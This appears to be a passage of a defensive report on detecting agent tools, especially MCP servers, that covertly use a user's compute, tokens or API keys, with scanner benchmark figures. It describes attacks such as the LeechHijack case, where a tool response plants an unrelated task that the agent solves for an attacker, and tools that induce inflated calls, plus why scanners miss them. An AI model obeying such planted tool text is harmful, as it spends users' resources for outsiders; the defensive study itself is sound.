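# Detecting tools that secretly consume an AI agent's compute, tokens or API quota

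## How agents use tools and how hidden consumption arises

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, calling an outside program (a tool) and reading the result, until it finishes the task. A tool might look up the weather, query a database or edit a file. It consists of a name, a description, a format for its arguments, some code, and the responses the code returns. Most people who run agents use tools written by others, which they install from public sites much as programmers install software packages. Any of these tools can consume the user's processor time, tokens (the units of text that models read and write, and by which providers bill), or the quota attached to an API key.

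Hidden consumption is any use of compute, tokens or API quota that a tool causes, the task does not need and nobody told the user about. The tool usually still works. A useful tool with malicious code added is usually called a Trojan tool, and a user who checks only the final answer will find nothing wrong with it. Detection therefore requires other evidence, such as the tool's code, the record of the run, the bill or the load on the machine.

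### One run, step by step

Much of the research on such tools concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic through which agents find and call tools. It has three parts. The host is the AI application itself, for instance a code editor with an assistant built in. The server is the program that offers the tools. Between them sits a client, a component inside the host that keeps up the connection to one server. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, put the number of publicly available servers at over 16,000 by August 2025, most of them the work of community developers, on hosting sites that had no robust auditing. (Skills, which are installable packages of written instructions, often with scripts, extend agents in a similar way.)

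Suppose a user asks an agent whether to take an umbrella in New York. The order of messages follows Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the section of the current specification that covers tools. The client first requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, description and argument format. The host adds these to the model's context, all the text the model reads before it writes anything, along with the host's own instructions and the user's question. The model then writes a call to the weather tool with "New York" as the location. The client sends this call to the server, which runs its code and returns a line of text with the temperature and cloud cover. The host adds the call and the response to the context and sends the entire context to the model again. The model then either answers the user or writes another call.

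The provider charges for the tokens the model reads (input) and writes (output), usually at a higher rate for output. Tool descriptions count as input at every step, even for tools that the agent never calls. A tool call counts as output when the model writes it, and as input at every later step. Running the tool's code uses no tokens, only processor time on whichever machine runs it, plus any fee that the tool's operator charges. The tool's response then counts as input at every later step. A tool therefore directly controls how much text it adds to the model's input, and the content of that text can also influence how much the model writes and how many more steps follow. An organisation that runs the model on its own hardware has no token bill, but the excess still uses energy and machine time.

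### The price of re-reading

The model keeps no memory between steps, so the host has to send the whole context every time. If the context starts at B tokens and each step adds a tokens, the model reads B tokens at the first step, B + a at the second, and B + (n−1)a at the n-th. The total input over n steps is

nB + a·n(n−1)/2.

With B = 2,000 and a = 1,000, an agent reads 20,000 input tokens over five steps and 230,000 over twenty, so four times as many steps use 11.5 times as much input. The amplification factor is the number of tokens used with a malicious tool divided by the number used with an honest one on the same tasks. If the honest tool needed five steps and the malicious version stretched the same task to twenty, the amplification factor for input would be 11.5.

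Prompt caching lowers the price of processing repeated text. The provider stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed and charges a reduced rate when a later request begins with exactly the same text. Agents benefit because each step repeats the previous context and adds to the end. With a perfect cache, the user pays the full rate once for each token, for B + a(n−1) tokens in all, and the reduced rate each time a token is reread. In the twenty-step run, that comes to 21,000 tokens at the full rate and 209,000 at the reduced rate. If the reduced rate were a tenth of the full rate (providers set their own), the run would cost as much as 41,900 uncached tokens, and the five-step run as much as 7,400. The ratio between them falls from 11.5 to about 5.7. The cost still grows quadratically with the number of steps, but with a smaller coefficient.

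A cache works only while the opening text stays the same. Partly for this reason, the July version of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026) has servers list their tools in a fixed order. A server may still change its list over time, and because tool descriptions normally come near the start of the context, everything after the change is then billed at the full rate again.

Output tokens can matter more than input tokens. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, measure cost in output tokens alone, which they describe as typically the main driver of API fees and hardware load. That is plausible for the runs they studied, in which a tool gets the model to write at great length, but it does not hold for every run. If the model writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens added at each step in the example above, twenty steps produce 4,000 output tokens against 230,000 input tokens.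 Output would then have to cost over fifty times as much per token to make up most of the bill, or a little over ten times as much with the assumed cache. A defender who counts tokens therefore needs to count both input and output.

### Four kinds of hidden consumption

Zhao and colleagues divide a tool into its metadata (the name, description and argument format), its internal logic and its return value. Hidden consumption can start in any of these, and where it starts largely determines what trace it leaves.

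A tool's internal logic can use the processor for other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, while doing its advertised job. The machine's owner gets a slower machine or a larger electricity or cloud bill, and the tool's author collects whatever the extra work yields. None of this work passes through the model, so the token count is the same as with a legitimate tool. Malicious code can also run before the tool is called. Zhao and colleagues point out that it can sit in the routine that starts a server, and that most hosts launch every registered server at each startup without asking the user again.

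Model work done for an outsider begins in the return value. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeechHijack*, describe a data-formatting tool that formats the data correctly and returns, along with the result, an unrelated reasoning task. The agent takes the task for part of its job and works through it, and the solution goes back to the attacker. The user pays for the tokens while the attacker gets model output for nothing. Across four families of models the attack succeeded in 77.25 percent of cases on average, with a resource overhead of 18.62 percent over the baseline. The second number is the awkward one for a defender. Agents vary from run to run anyway, and an extra fifth is easy to put down to a hard question or a wordy model. (An MCP feature named sampling gives servers a more open route, since it lets them request text from the host's model; the maintainers deprecated it in July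 2026.)

In the third case, inflated or repeated tool calls, the extra tokens serve nobody's task. The tool's text leads the agent to call it repeatedly, or to write very long arguments, before the tool returns the result. Zhou and colleagues report that output tokens per query rose by factors ranging from about 66 to 658, with the largest increase going from 87 tokens to 57,255. The user pays for the extra tokens or, on shared hardware, everyone using the same machine waits longer. It is less clear who gains. A tool operator who charges per call would profit directly. Otherwise the motive has to be to cause damage by draining a budget or slowing a service, perhaps a competitor's.

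However, repetition alone is weak evidence of a malicious tool, because benign tools cause it too. Under the MCP specification, clients should pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its call and retry. A server may also ask for missing information, after which the client resubmits the original call. Models also loop or over-explain when no malicious tool is involved.

A dishonest tool can misuse a user's API key, the secret string a provider uses to identify and bill an account. Tools that query paid services need a key, so users routinely supply one, often through the settings with which the host starts a server. The tool can then use the key for its own requests or pass it to someone else, and the account holder pays. These requests go straight to the provider without passing through the agent, so they don't add to its token count or leave anything unusual in its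 log.

### The OWASP category

The closest standard category for hidden consumption is "Unbounded Consumption", an entry in the list of top risks for language-model applications kept by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The older version of the entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, covers applications that allow users "to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one use of the model to produce output. It lists denial of service, economic loss, model theft and degraded service as harms. One of its examples is "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up a pay-per-use bill until the operator cannot afford it. In that scenario, the attacker is a user of the application and the victim is its operator. This fits malicious tools poorly, because the user pays for the consumption they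 cause.

OWASP (2026) replaced that edition in August. The basic definition survives, judging by the paraphrase in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, but the entry has moved from tenth place to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary that quotes the new text, the entry now focuses on how attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves" through crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows. It recommends token-based cost controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers that halt an agent, because OWASP considers limits on the number of requests no longer sufficient.

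Stolen credentials cover the misuse of keys, and manipulated workflows cover both outside work and inflated calls reasonably well. Mining by a tool's own code does not fit because it involves no inference, and it belongs more naturally under the list's separate supply chain entry. The sixth-place ranking is not a count of malicious tools. OWASP checked this edition's ranking against 7,714 recorded incidents of all kinds, but Invicti reports that practitioners' votes still carried three-quarters of the weight.

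### What a defender can see, and when

Before installing a tool, a reviewer can examine its documentation and sometimes its code. Static scanning searches the code or description for suspicious patterns without running the tool. LLM code review uses a language model to assess the same material. Both methods can in principle find a mining routine or a stray use of a key, but only in the version examined. Zhao and colleagues note that a server's launch settings may make the host fetch the newest version at every start, so the code that runs may differ from the code that was reviewed. A tool's description of itself is weak evidence. The protocol lets a tool include annotations about its own behaviour, but the specification requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

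While the agent works, a monitor (a model or program that watches a run, or reads its log afterwards, and raises alarms) can follow the calls, their arguments, the responses and the running token count. Since July 2026, each MCP request sent over the web has included the tool's name in its header, so a gateway between client and server can count calls without opening the messages. The operating system can show processor load, new processes and network connections, and a sandbox (a closed-off environment with limited rights) can both record and restrict them. The MCP specification says that a human should be able to refuse a tool call, but that person sees the call's arguments and not what the code does with them. The specification also requires servers to enforce rate limits, which gives little protection when the server is the source of the hidden consumption.

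After a run, a reviewer can check the invoices and the trajectory, which is the full record of model outputs, tool calls and tool responses. Outside work and inflated calls both leave text in the trajectory, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that model-based reviewers will find it, because such reviewers depend on known patterns of risk. If a key is stolen, the provider's usage records may be the only evidence, and the user can trace the usage to a particular tool only if that tool had its own key.

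Hidden consumption is generally harder to detect when the tool is remote. A local server runs on the user's machine, where its files and processes can be inspected. With a remote server, the user typically has only an address, so they cannot scan the code or watch the process, and the operator can change the program at any moment without sending the user an update. The only remaining evidence is the tool's description, the calls, the responses, their timing and the token count. Mining on a remote server uses the operator's own electricity, so it does not consume the user's resources. Outside work and inflated calls remain visible in the agent's context wherever the tool runs, but the user cannot see what a remote tool does with a key it has been given.

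Local tools can also be hard to monitor. In the fully local set-up that Zhang and colleagues describe, the agent and its tools run as a single process and share one permission to use the network, so it is hard to tell which tool opened a connection. A host can avoid this problem by starting each server as its own process.

### How studies score a detector

Each case in a test of a detector falls into one of four groups. The counts below are invented and describe a detector that examined 100 malicious tools and 400 harmless ones.

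| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The detection rate (or recall) is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 20 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, 40 of 400, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 80 of 120, or about 67 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate), or about 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

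Precision and F1 both depend on how many harmless cases are in the test set, and real collections of tools contain far more of them than most test sets do. Results also depend on whether a study counts tools, whole runs or single calls. A detector that catches 80 percent of malicious tools may not catch 80 percent of the runs in which those tools did harm. None of these rates include overhead, which is the extra time, tokens or money the detector itself uses.

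## Code scanners and tools that take over processors

A defender looking for hidden mining has to examine the tool's code or the load on the machine, and the code is easier to check because nobody has to run it. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six existing scanners find malicious behaviour in the code of agent tools. Its benchmark covers 13 behaviours. Most involve stealing, corrupting or destroying data, but four relate to hidden consumption: taking over the processor (CPU), taking over the graphics processor (GPU), prolonging a tool's response time, and misusing the user's credentials for requests to an outside service.

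Benchmarks seldom include attacks of this kind. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own collection of recorded attacks with eight earlier benchmarks, only one of which covers resource exhaustion.

### What the benchmark contains

The standalone set holds 1,300 tools, 100 for each behaviour, that do only the malicious job. The Trojan set holds 5,727 tools, 440 or 441 for each behaviour. Each is a real tool from a public listing site with one malicious function added. To measure false alarms, Hu and colleagues left another 4,846 real tools unmodified. These come from 1,147 repositories (folders of source code for one project, which often hold several tools). All the tools are written in Python, and 88 percent of the real ones are under 100 lines long. The group ran 130 of the Trojan tools by hand, and every one did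 both its advertised job and the hidden one.

Some of the four behaviours resemble hidden consumption more closely than others. The CPU and GPU tools only keep the hardware busy, so they test whether a scanner can recognise the load itself. A real mining tool would also have to fetch work and send back results, which would give a scanner more to find. A tool that prolongs its response may be computing or merely waiting, and waiting delays the user but barely uses the processor. Credential abuse is the closest to theft of API quota, but a tool qualifies for that group in the benchmark once it has logged in to a mock service with the user's key and made a request, however little quota it uses.

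### How each scanner decides

VirusTotal, a Google service, runs a file through many antivirus engines and collects their results. Hu and colleagues counted a tool as detected if at least one engine flagged it. Antivirus engines work best on malicious code that someone has already reported, so they are of little help with newly written tools.

Bandit is a free scanner that looks for security mistakes in Python programs. It parses the source code into a syntax tree, in which every import, function call and loop is a node, and checks the nodes against a fixed list of rules. This takes very little compute. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), which compares Bandit with agents, treats its computing needs as irrelevant compared with those of even the smallest language model.

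Semgrep also matches source code against patterns. Hu and colleagues gave it extra malicious-code rules that focus on obfuscation (deliberately disguised code) and on programs that build and execute new code while running.

The other three scanners target agent tools specifically, and all use a language model. Tencent A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard) combines conventional static analysis with a model that analyzes the code and the files around it. Cisco MCP Scanner combines fixed patterns, a model that analyzes the code in context, and Cisco's own detection engines. AntGroup MCPScan starts with taint analysis, which traces data from where it enters a program to operations where it could do harm, and then uses a model to assess the result. Hu and colleagues also report a combined scanner, which raises an alarm whenever any of the six does.

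### Missed tools

The table gives each scanner's false negative rate in percent.

| Behaviour and set | VirusTotal | Bandit | Semgrep | Tencent A.I.G | Cisco | AntGroup | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU hijacking, standalone | 100 | 8 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 8 |
| CPU hijacking, Trojan | 100 | 5.2 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 5.2 |
| GPU hijacking, standalone | 100 | 95 | 88 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
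| GPU hijacking, Trojan | 100 | 30.0 | 56.1 | 81.8 | 100 | 61.8 | 21.5 |
| Prolonged response, standalone | 100 | 16 | 100 | 72 | 100 | 96 | 16 |
| Prolonged response, Trojan | 100 | 5.9 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 95.0 | 60.0 | 5.7 |
| Credential abuse, standalone | 100 | 15 | 100 | 34 | 1 | 49 | 0 |
| Credential abuse, Trojan | 100 | 5.0 | 61.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 | 55.8 | 5.0 |

(For the Trojan rows, VirusTotal's figures rest on a random 100 tools per behaviour, because the service limits how many files a user can submit.)

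Bandit caught 92 of the 100 standalone CPU tools, while no other scanner caught more than four. In both sets, the combined scanner missed exactly as many CPU tools as Bandit alone, so the other five scanners caught none that Bandit had missed. But Bandit missed 95 of 100 standalone GPU tools, which suggests that it doesn't detect resource abuse in general.

For credential abuse, by contrast, Cisco's scanner missed one in 100 standalone tools but over half of the Trojan tools. Many legitimate tools log in to a service with a key, and an extra request that uses a key is probably easier to overlook among normal ones.

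For the three other behaviours, most scanners did better on the Trojan set than on the standalone set, even though the Trojan set mixes malicious code with benign code. Hu and colleagues suggest that malicious code may look more out of place inside an ordinary tool than it does alone, or that the scanners may be reacting to the benign code.

### The same scanners on harmless tools

The false positive rates, again in percent, support the second explanation. VirusTotal raised no false alarms at all and is left out.

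| Category | Repositories | Bandit | Semgrep | Tencent A.I.G | Cisco | AntGroup | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 224 | 58.5 | 12.5 | 35.3 | 0.4 | 27.7 | 61.2 |
| Communication | 70 | 61.4 | 15.7 | 47.1 | 0 | 25.7 | 65.7 |
| Development | 210 | 76.2 | 25.7 | 33.3 | 1.9 | 42.9 | 76.2 |
| Web scraping | 70 | 55.7 | 12.9 | 40.0 | 0 | 48.6 | 58.6 |
| Cloud service | 124 | 62.9 | 14.5 | 41.1 | 0 | 37.9 | 72.6 |
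| File system | 75 | 68.0 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 0 | 54.7 | 73.3 |
| Search | 164 | 52.4 | 15.9 | 39.0 | 0.6 | 32.9 | 53.0 |
| Version control | 9 | 55.6 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Database | 99 | 70.7 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 0 | 27.3 | 75.8 |
| Cloud storage | 17 | 82.4 | 11.8 | 29.4 | 0 | 58.8 | 82.4 |
| Other | 85 | 50.6 | 8.2 | 34.1 | 1.2 | 30.6 | 50.6 |

Bandit flagged between 51 and 82 percent of the harmless repositories in each category. Across all categories, that comes to 720 of 1,147, or 63 percent. The combined scanner's rates spanned the same range and came to 66 percent overall. Cisco's scanner flagged only seven repositories. Some of the supposedly harmless tools could have been malicious, so two of the authors read 200 that the combined scanner had flagged and found nothing malicious.

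Some of the detection rates mean little when compared with how often the scanners flag harmless code. Tencent A.I.G flagged 29 percent of the Trojan tools that hijack the CPU and 18 percent of those that hijack the GPU, but 38 percent of the harmless repositories. AntGroup MCPScan flagged 27 percent of the CPU Trojans and 36 percent of the harmless repositories. Because both scanners flagged harmless code more often than CPU Trojans, an alarm from either is not evidence of CPU hijacking. An alarm from Cisco's scanner is some evidence, since it flagged 10 percent of CPU Trojans and only 0.6 percent of harmless repositories, but a user who relied on it would miss nine in ten CPU Trojans.

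Hu and colleagues also report each scanner's accuracy, the share of all cases it classified correctly. Bandit scores 75.2 percent and the combined scanner scores 81.4 percent, the highest of all. These figures are not very informative because malicious tools make up 7,027 of the 8,174 cases, so a program that flagged every case would score 86 percent.

Another difficulty is that misses are counted per tool but false alarms are counted per repository, because the scanners examine a whole repository at once. Each repository has about four harmless tools on average. A repository with many tools has more code that a rule can match, and a flag affects all its tools, so the false alarm rate per tool can be much higher than the rate per repository.

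Semgrep flagged none of the standalone tools that prolong their response but 37 percent of the Trojan versions, so nearly all of those alarms presumably come from the benign code around the malicious function. Its false positive rate per repository is only 17 percent, but the gap between the two rates may come entirely from the unit of counting rather than from any ability to detect slow tools.

### Does Bandit recognise processor abuse?

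The same kind of comparison suggests that Bandit flags Trojan tools mostly because of their honest code. It missed all 100 standalone tools that encrypt the user's files, but flagged 68.6 percent of the Trojan tools that do so. The GPU figures give almost the same number. Suppose the honest code triggers Bandit in a share h of tools, and the GPU code does so independently in 5 percent. Bandit then misses a GPU Trojan only if neither part triggers it, which has probability (1 − h) × 0.95. The observed miss rate is 0.30, so h is about 0.68. Bandit would therefore have flagged roughly two-thirds of these tools before anyone added malicious code to them.

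This estimate assumes that a rule treats code the same way wherever it appears, which is not always true. Semgrep caught only one in 100 standalone file-encrypting tools but over 99 percent of the Trojan versions. That is far more than the honest code could account for, so something about the combined code must match one of Semgrep's rules. For Bandit, however, two unrelated behaviours give nearly the same estimate, which is close to the 63 percent of harmless repositories it flagged.

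CPU hijacking remains a partial exception. Bandit flagged 95 percent of those Trojan tools, well above two-thirds, so something in their code does trigger it, but its rules make it unlikely that the trigger is processor use. The documentation page *Test Plugins* sorts these rules into seven groups: miscellaneous tests, misconfigured applications and frameworks, blacklisted calls, blacklisted imports, cryptography, injection, and cross-site scripting (the insertion of hostile code into web pages). None of the groups concerns processor time, memory, endless loops or the GPU.

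Many of Bandit's rules apply to very ordinary code. One flags `assert` statements, which programmers use to check their assumptions, and another flags web requests without a time limit. The manual from PyCQA, the group that maintains Bandit, also lists rules for Python's standard random-number generator and the old hash function MD5. A settings file on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, includes a rule for importing `subprocess`, the module Python programs use to start other programs. According to Bandit's documentation, the import rules cover modules with "possible security implications", which describes a very large number of modules.

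Several of Bandit's rules could plausibly explain the result. Programs that keep a CPU busy often do so by hashing or by generating random numbers, and Bandit warns about both because careless programmers use weak versions of them in cryptography. A tool that shuffles a playlist would trigger the same random-number rule. GPU work usually runs through numerical libraries that these rules do not cover, which would explain the 95 percent miss rate. This explanation is an inference, because Hu and colleagues report whether Bandit raised an alarm but not which rule triggered it. Counting the alarms for each rule would be an easy way to check.

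Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, ran Bandit on 40 tools that use far more resources than their descriptions disclose. Bandit flagged two of them (5 percent). It scanned single tools here rather than whole repositories, so it had less legitimate code to flag by mistake, but a scanner that recognised excessive resource use should still have flagged more.

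### Why heavy computation looks ordinary

Most of what scanners look for involves a forbidden combination of steps. For example, code that steals a password has to read it and then send it somewhere, so a scanner can search for both steps and use taint analysis to connect them. Heavy computation doesn't require reading a secret, getting special permission or sending data anywhere. It consists of the same loops and arithmetic found in tools that compress video, index documents or run a small model on the user's own machine. Scanners also generally can't determine from the text how long a loop will run, since this often depends on inputs that aren't available during the scan.

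The results for Cisco's scanner fit this account closely. In the standalone set, it missed at most 7 percent of the tools for each of four behaviours, all of which use a network connection: sending the user's data to an outside server, sending local files to one, abusing credentials and downloading a program. For each of the other nine behaviours, it missed at least 91 percent. Those nine include both kinds of processor hijacking, as well as deleting records and encrypting files, which do a lot of damage but happen entirely on the machine.

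*VIPER-MCP* (2026), which tested scanners on 260 MCP servers, offers another possible reason for the misses. It attributes the errors of Cisco's scanner to its language model, which classified tools by their descriptions and not by their code. A tool with a modest description and a mining routine would then look safe. This explanation doesn't fit Hu and colleagues' results very well, because a scanner that didn't examine the code could hardly catch 99 percent of standalone credential abuse with almost no false alarms. The two groups may have used different settings, and *VIPER-MCP* tested for programmers' mistakes, not deliberate attacks.

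An LLM-based scanner did better in *When MCP Servers Attack*, in which Zhao and colleagues ran two scanners on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. AI-Infra-Guard (called Tencent A.I.G above), with GPT-4o as its language model, identified all ten servers that run malicious code at startup and seven of the ten with malicious code inside a tool. The other scanner, mcp-scan, which mainly reads tool descriptions, found four of the 120.

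Detecting ten out of ten does not necessarily contradict the 96 percent miss rate for CPU hijacking, because Zhao and colleagues give no separate figure for resource abuse. Their startup category includes cryptocurrency mining, but also installing backdoors and reading private data, which are easier to recognise. The malicious code in the ten startup servers also came from a set of only seven pieces. However, the scoring was stricter than in *MalTool*, because a detection counted only if the scanner identified the actual attack. Zhao and colleagues tested no harmless servers, so their results give no false positive rate.

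A scan with AI-Infra-Guard cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes, and the verdict could change from one scan to the next. At that rate, scanning the 1,147 harmless repositories one after another would cost about $570 and take about 190 hours. A site that lists tools could afford that, but each round of new versions would cost as much again to scan. The second scanner, mcp-scan, has to launch a server to examine it, so a mining routine in the startup code begins to run before the scan has finished.

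### Comparing the code with the description

A tool's stated purpose might help separate honest from malicious computation when the code alone doesn't. A weather tool, unlike an image generator, has no reason to occupy a GPU. Hu and colleagues therefore propose, but did not build, scanners that check a tool's code against its description for discrepancies. Shi and colleagues built one that looks for undeclared resource use, among other things.

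The program DCIChecker first collects the tool's description and the relevant code: the tool's main function, the project's own functions that it calls (up to three levels deep), and a list of sensitive operations. It then asks a language model two opposite questions, whether the description and the code are consistent and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt has the model weigh the two arguments and decide.

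The model's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Shi and colleagues asked it to confirm consistency in 400 real tools, it found only 47 percent of the true mismatches. When they asked it to look for inconsistency, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were wrong. With both questions and the deciding step, it found 97.5 percent of the mismatches, and 96 percent of its alarms were correct. The deciding step was needed for 153 of the 400 tools, so a check took about 2.4 requests to the model on average.

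DCIChecker flagged all 40 test cases of undeclared resource use. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, flagged nine, Bandit two and Semgrep none. This is good evidence that the proposal can work, though the cases were fairly clear. A language model wrote three candidates for each case, and a human expert picked the best. In one example from the paper, a tool described as searching local files by name first builds an index of the entire disk. Nobody has published results for DCIChecker on the *MalTool* sets, where the benign tools are more varied and the malicious function is a small part of the tool.

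The 97.5 percent detection rate is also higher than users should expect in practice. Shi and colleagues sampled 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, but in the full set it passed 15,123 tools and flagged only 1,907. Five of the 200 passed tools in the sample contained a mismatch. If that share holds for all the passed tools, DCIChecker missed about 380 mismatches and correctly found about 1,830, a detection rate of 83 percent. By the same calculation, its false positive rate is only about 0.5 percent. Both rates are rough estimates, and the first depends on just five tools.

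The larger obstacle is that many mismatches are innocent. DCIChecker found inconsistencies in 9.9 percent of 19,200 real tools, and 35 percent of the servers had at least one. Many come from outdated documentation or from developers who describe features they have yet to write. A site that blocked every server with a mismatch would reject about the same share of servers as Tencent A.I.G flagged among the harmless repositories.

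A defender looking for hidden consumption could ignore most of these alarms. Undeclared side effects, which include data leaks and changed files as well as resource use, account for a quarter of the mismatches, or about 2.8 percent of the tools that DCIChecker could check. The only real example of undeclared resource use that Shi and colleagues describe is a document converter that leaves intermediate files on the disk, which is hardly theft.

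A description also rarely specifies how much computation a task should need. Shi and colleagues define undeclared resource use as an effect that the description omits and that uses more resources than some threshold. Because DCIChecker never runs the code, the language model has to estimate resource use from the text. The estimate is good enough for a weather tool that occupies a GPU, but not much help with an image generator that uses the GPU for two minutes when one minute would be enough, because the description already accounts for GPU use. The method also requires source code and a usable description, and 11 percent of the tools that Shi and colleagues collected had no description at all.

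### Measuring the load instead

Measuring a tool's behaviour directly would avoid the guesswork, and *MalTool* already does this. Before accepting a malicious tool into its benchmark, *MalTool* ran it in a controlled environment to check that it behaved as intended. A CPU tool had to raise processor utilisation above 90 percent for more than 5 seconds. A GPU tool had to raise both GPU utilisation and GPU memory use above 50 percent for more than 5 seconds. A tool designed to prolong its response had to take longer than 60 seconds.

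These checks don't examine the code, so innocent-looking code doesn't affect the result. They also detect the cases that the scanners miss, including the GPU tools that got past six combined scanners 85 percent of the time. A listing site could install each new tool in a sandbox, call it a few times with ordinary inputs and record the load. The response check takes at most a minute per call, so calling each of the 4,846 harmless tools once would take at most 81 hours on one machine.

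However, Hu and colleagues used the checks only to confirm malicious behaviour and did not evaluate them as a detector. The benchmark includes only those standalone tools that the checks confirmed as malicious, so their detection rate on these tools would be 100 percent by construction. The false positive rate is missing, and measuring it requires running the harmless tools as well. Some of those would surely exceed the limits. Software development tools compile programs, which can occupy every core of a processor, and a web scraping tool may wait more than a minute for a slow site.

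King and colleagues' measurements suggest that the overlap could be considerable. They recorded programs' requests to the operating system during 4,047 agent sessions, some with attacks and some without. On the most informative measures, the median harmless session looked the same as the median malicious one, and the two kinds differed only in the top tenth or so of values. These records cover files, network connections and new processes, but not processor load. A loop that only computes makes few requests to the operating system, so a defender would have to measure load separately.

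The limits would need adjusting. A program that fully occupies one core of an eight-core machine uses only 12.5 percent of total capacity, so it exceeds a 90 percent limit only if the limit applies to a single core rather than to all of them. Five seconds is long enough to confirm that a test program works, but the burden on the user depends on total processor time over days or weeks, including time when the agent isn't calling the tool. A useful detector would therefore add up each tool's processor time and compare it with the number and type of calls, or with an earlier version of the same tool.

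Running unfamiliar tools automatically is harder than scanning them. Many need an account, a database or particular files before they do anything, and Hu and colleagues had to set these up by hand for the 130 Trojan tools they tried. In their benchmark, the hidden code runs every time the agent calls the tool, so one successful call is enough to expose it. Other tools may behave differently from one call to the next, so one call with a normal load would not show that they are safe.

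## Log review and tools that give the agent outside work

A tool can give the agent outside work by putting an unrelated task in its response. The agent's model then solves that task at the user's expense. Measuring processor load would not expose the tool, because it does almost no computing itself, but the bill and the agent's trajectory contain evidence of the extra work. The main test case is still LeechHijack, an attack that Zhang and colleagues built to study this kind of tool. They tried to detect it with scanners, token and time counts, and a language model that reads the finished log.

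### The experiment

In a hijacked run, the agent sends its solution to the outside task in a later call to the tool. Only after that call does the tool return the result the agent needed, and the agent then answers the user normally. The log therefore contains three things that should not appear in a run that wasn't hijacked: a tool response with an unrelated task, the agent's work on that task, and a call whose arguments don't fit the user's question.

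Zhang and colleagues took the user tasks from the benchmarks GAIA, which tests general assistants on web searches and multi-step problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The outside work came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each run allowed at most 20 tool calls, and the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, was set to zero.

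The experiment covered three types of deployment. In local deployments, the agent and its tools both run on the user's machine. In hybrid deployments, the tools run on a remote server, and in cloud deployments, everything is remote. For the framework, the program that runs the model in a loop, Zhang and colleagues used OpenManus in the local and cloud deployments and Pydantic-AI and OWL in the hybrid ones. They compared the four models only in local OpenManus, and compared the frameworks only with DeepSeek.

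The headline success rate of 77.25 percent is the mean of six results that all come from DeepSeek, so it does not describe the four models together. On GAIA tasks in local OpenManus, the rate was 75.61 percent for GPT-4o, 67.91 for DeepSeek, 65.00 for Qwen and 43.62 for Gemini, which averages 63 percent. These figures appear to count correct answers to the exam questions, since Zhang and colleagues compare them with each model's published MMLU score. A wrong answer is worth little to the attacker but costs the user just as much, so hidden consumption was probably more common than successful attacks.

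The 18.62 percent overhead is the average number of tokens used by one outside task, as a share of those used in a benign run. Running time rose by only 3.33 percent, or about three seconds per task. Most of the extra tokens were input, because the model had to reread its context while working on the outside task. The share depended heavily on the length of the run. It was under 3 percent for GAIA browser tasks in the cloud, where a benign run used almost 150,000 tokens, and 37 percent for GPQA research tasks with Pydantic-AI, where a benign run used 19,000. A plain average over all 49 combinations of set-up, tool category and benchmark gives about 13 percent, so the 18.62 percent figure is presumably weighted.

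The user's own answers were mostly as good as before. With OWL, accuracy on the user's tasks changed by less than one percentage point on average. But with Pydantic-AI it fell in six of seven categories, by about 12 points on average, and in one category from 62.5 to 37.5 percent. A user with that set-up might well notice a problem, although worse answers alone wouldn't indicate theft. Some of the smaller changes mean very little. DeepSeek's fall from 62.07 to 58.62 percent on GAIA research tasks, for example, is what one more wrong answer in a set of 29 questions would produce.

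### Scanners that never see the response

Zhang and colleagues ran two MCP server scanners, MCP-scan and MCP-watch, on their malicious tools. MCP-scan raised one warning, about a calculator whose description listed the symbols for the four arithmetic operations. The scanner misclassified those symbols as signs of prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions to a model), so a harmless calculator with the same description would have triggered the same warning.

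MCP-watch reported the same 13 problems in the malicious and clean versions, ten of high severity and three of medium severity. They were four cases of prompt injection, three of changes to tools, three of server spoofing, two protocol violations and one access problem. Anyone who rejected tools with high-severity findings would have rejected both versions.

Zhang and colleagues describe both scanners as static analysis of a tool's source code, but this is doubtful for MCP-scan. Its developer, Invariant Labs, says in the announcement *Introducing MCP-Scan* that the program connects to servers, retrieves the tool descriptions and checks them for malicious instructions. The unrelated task was in the tool's responses, which the program did not examine, so better rules for descriptions would not have helped. MCP-watch does scan code, and Socket, a site that monitors software packages, shows how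 to run it on a repository or a local folder. But an outside task that a remote server sends during the run is not in the code either. A scanner could at most find the code that fetches the task, and many legitimate tools also fetch text from servers.

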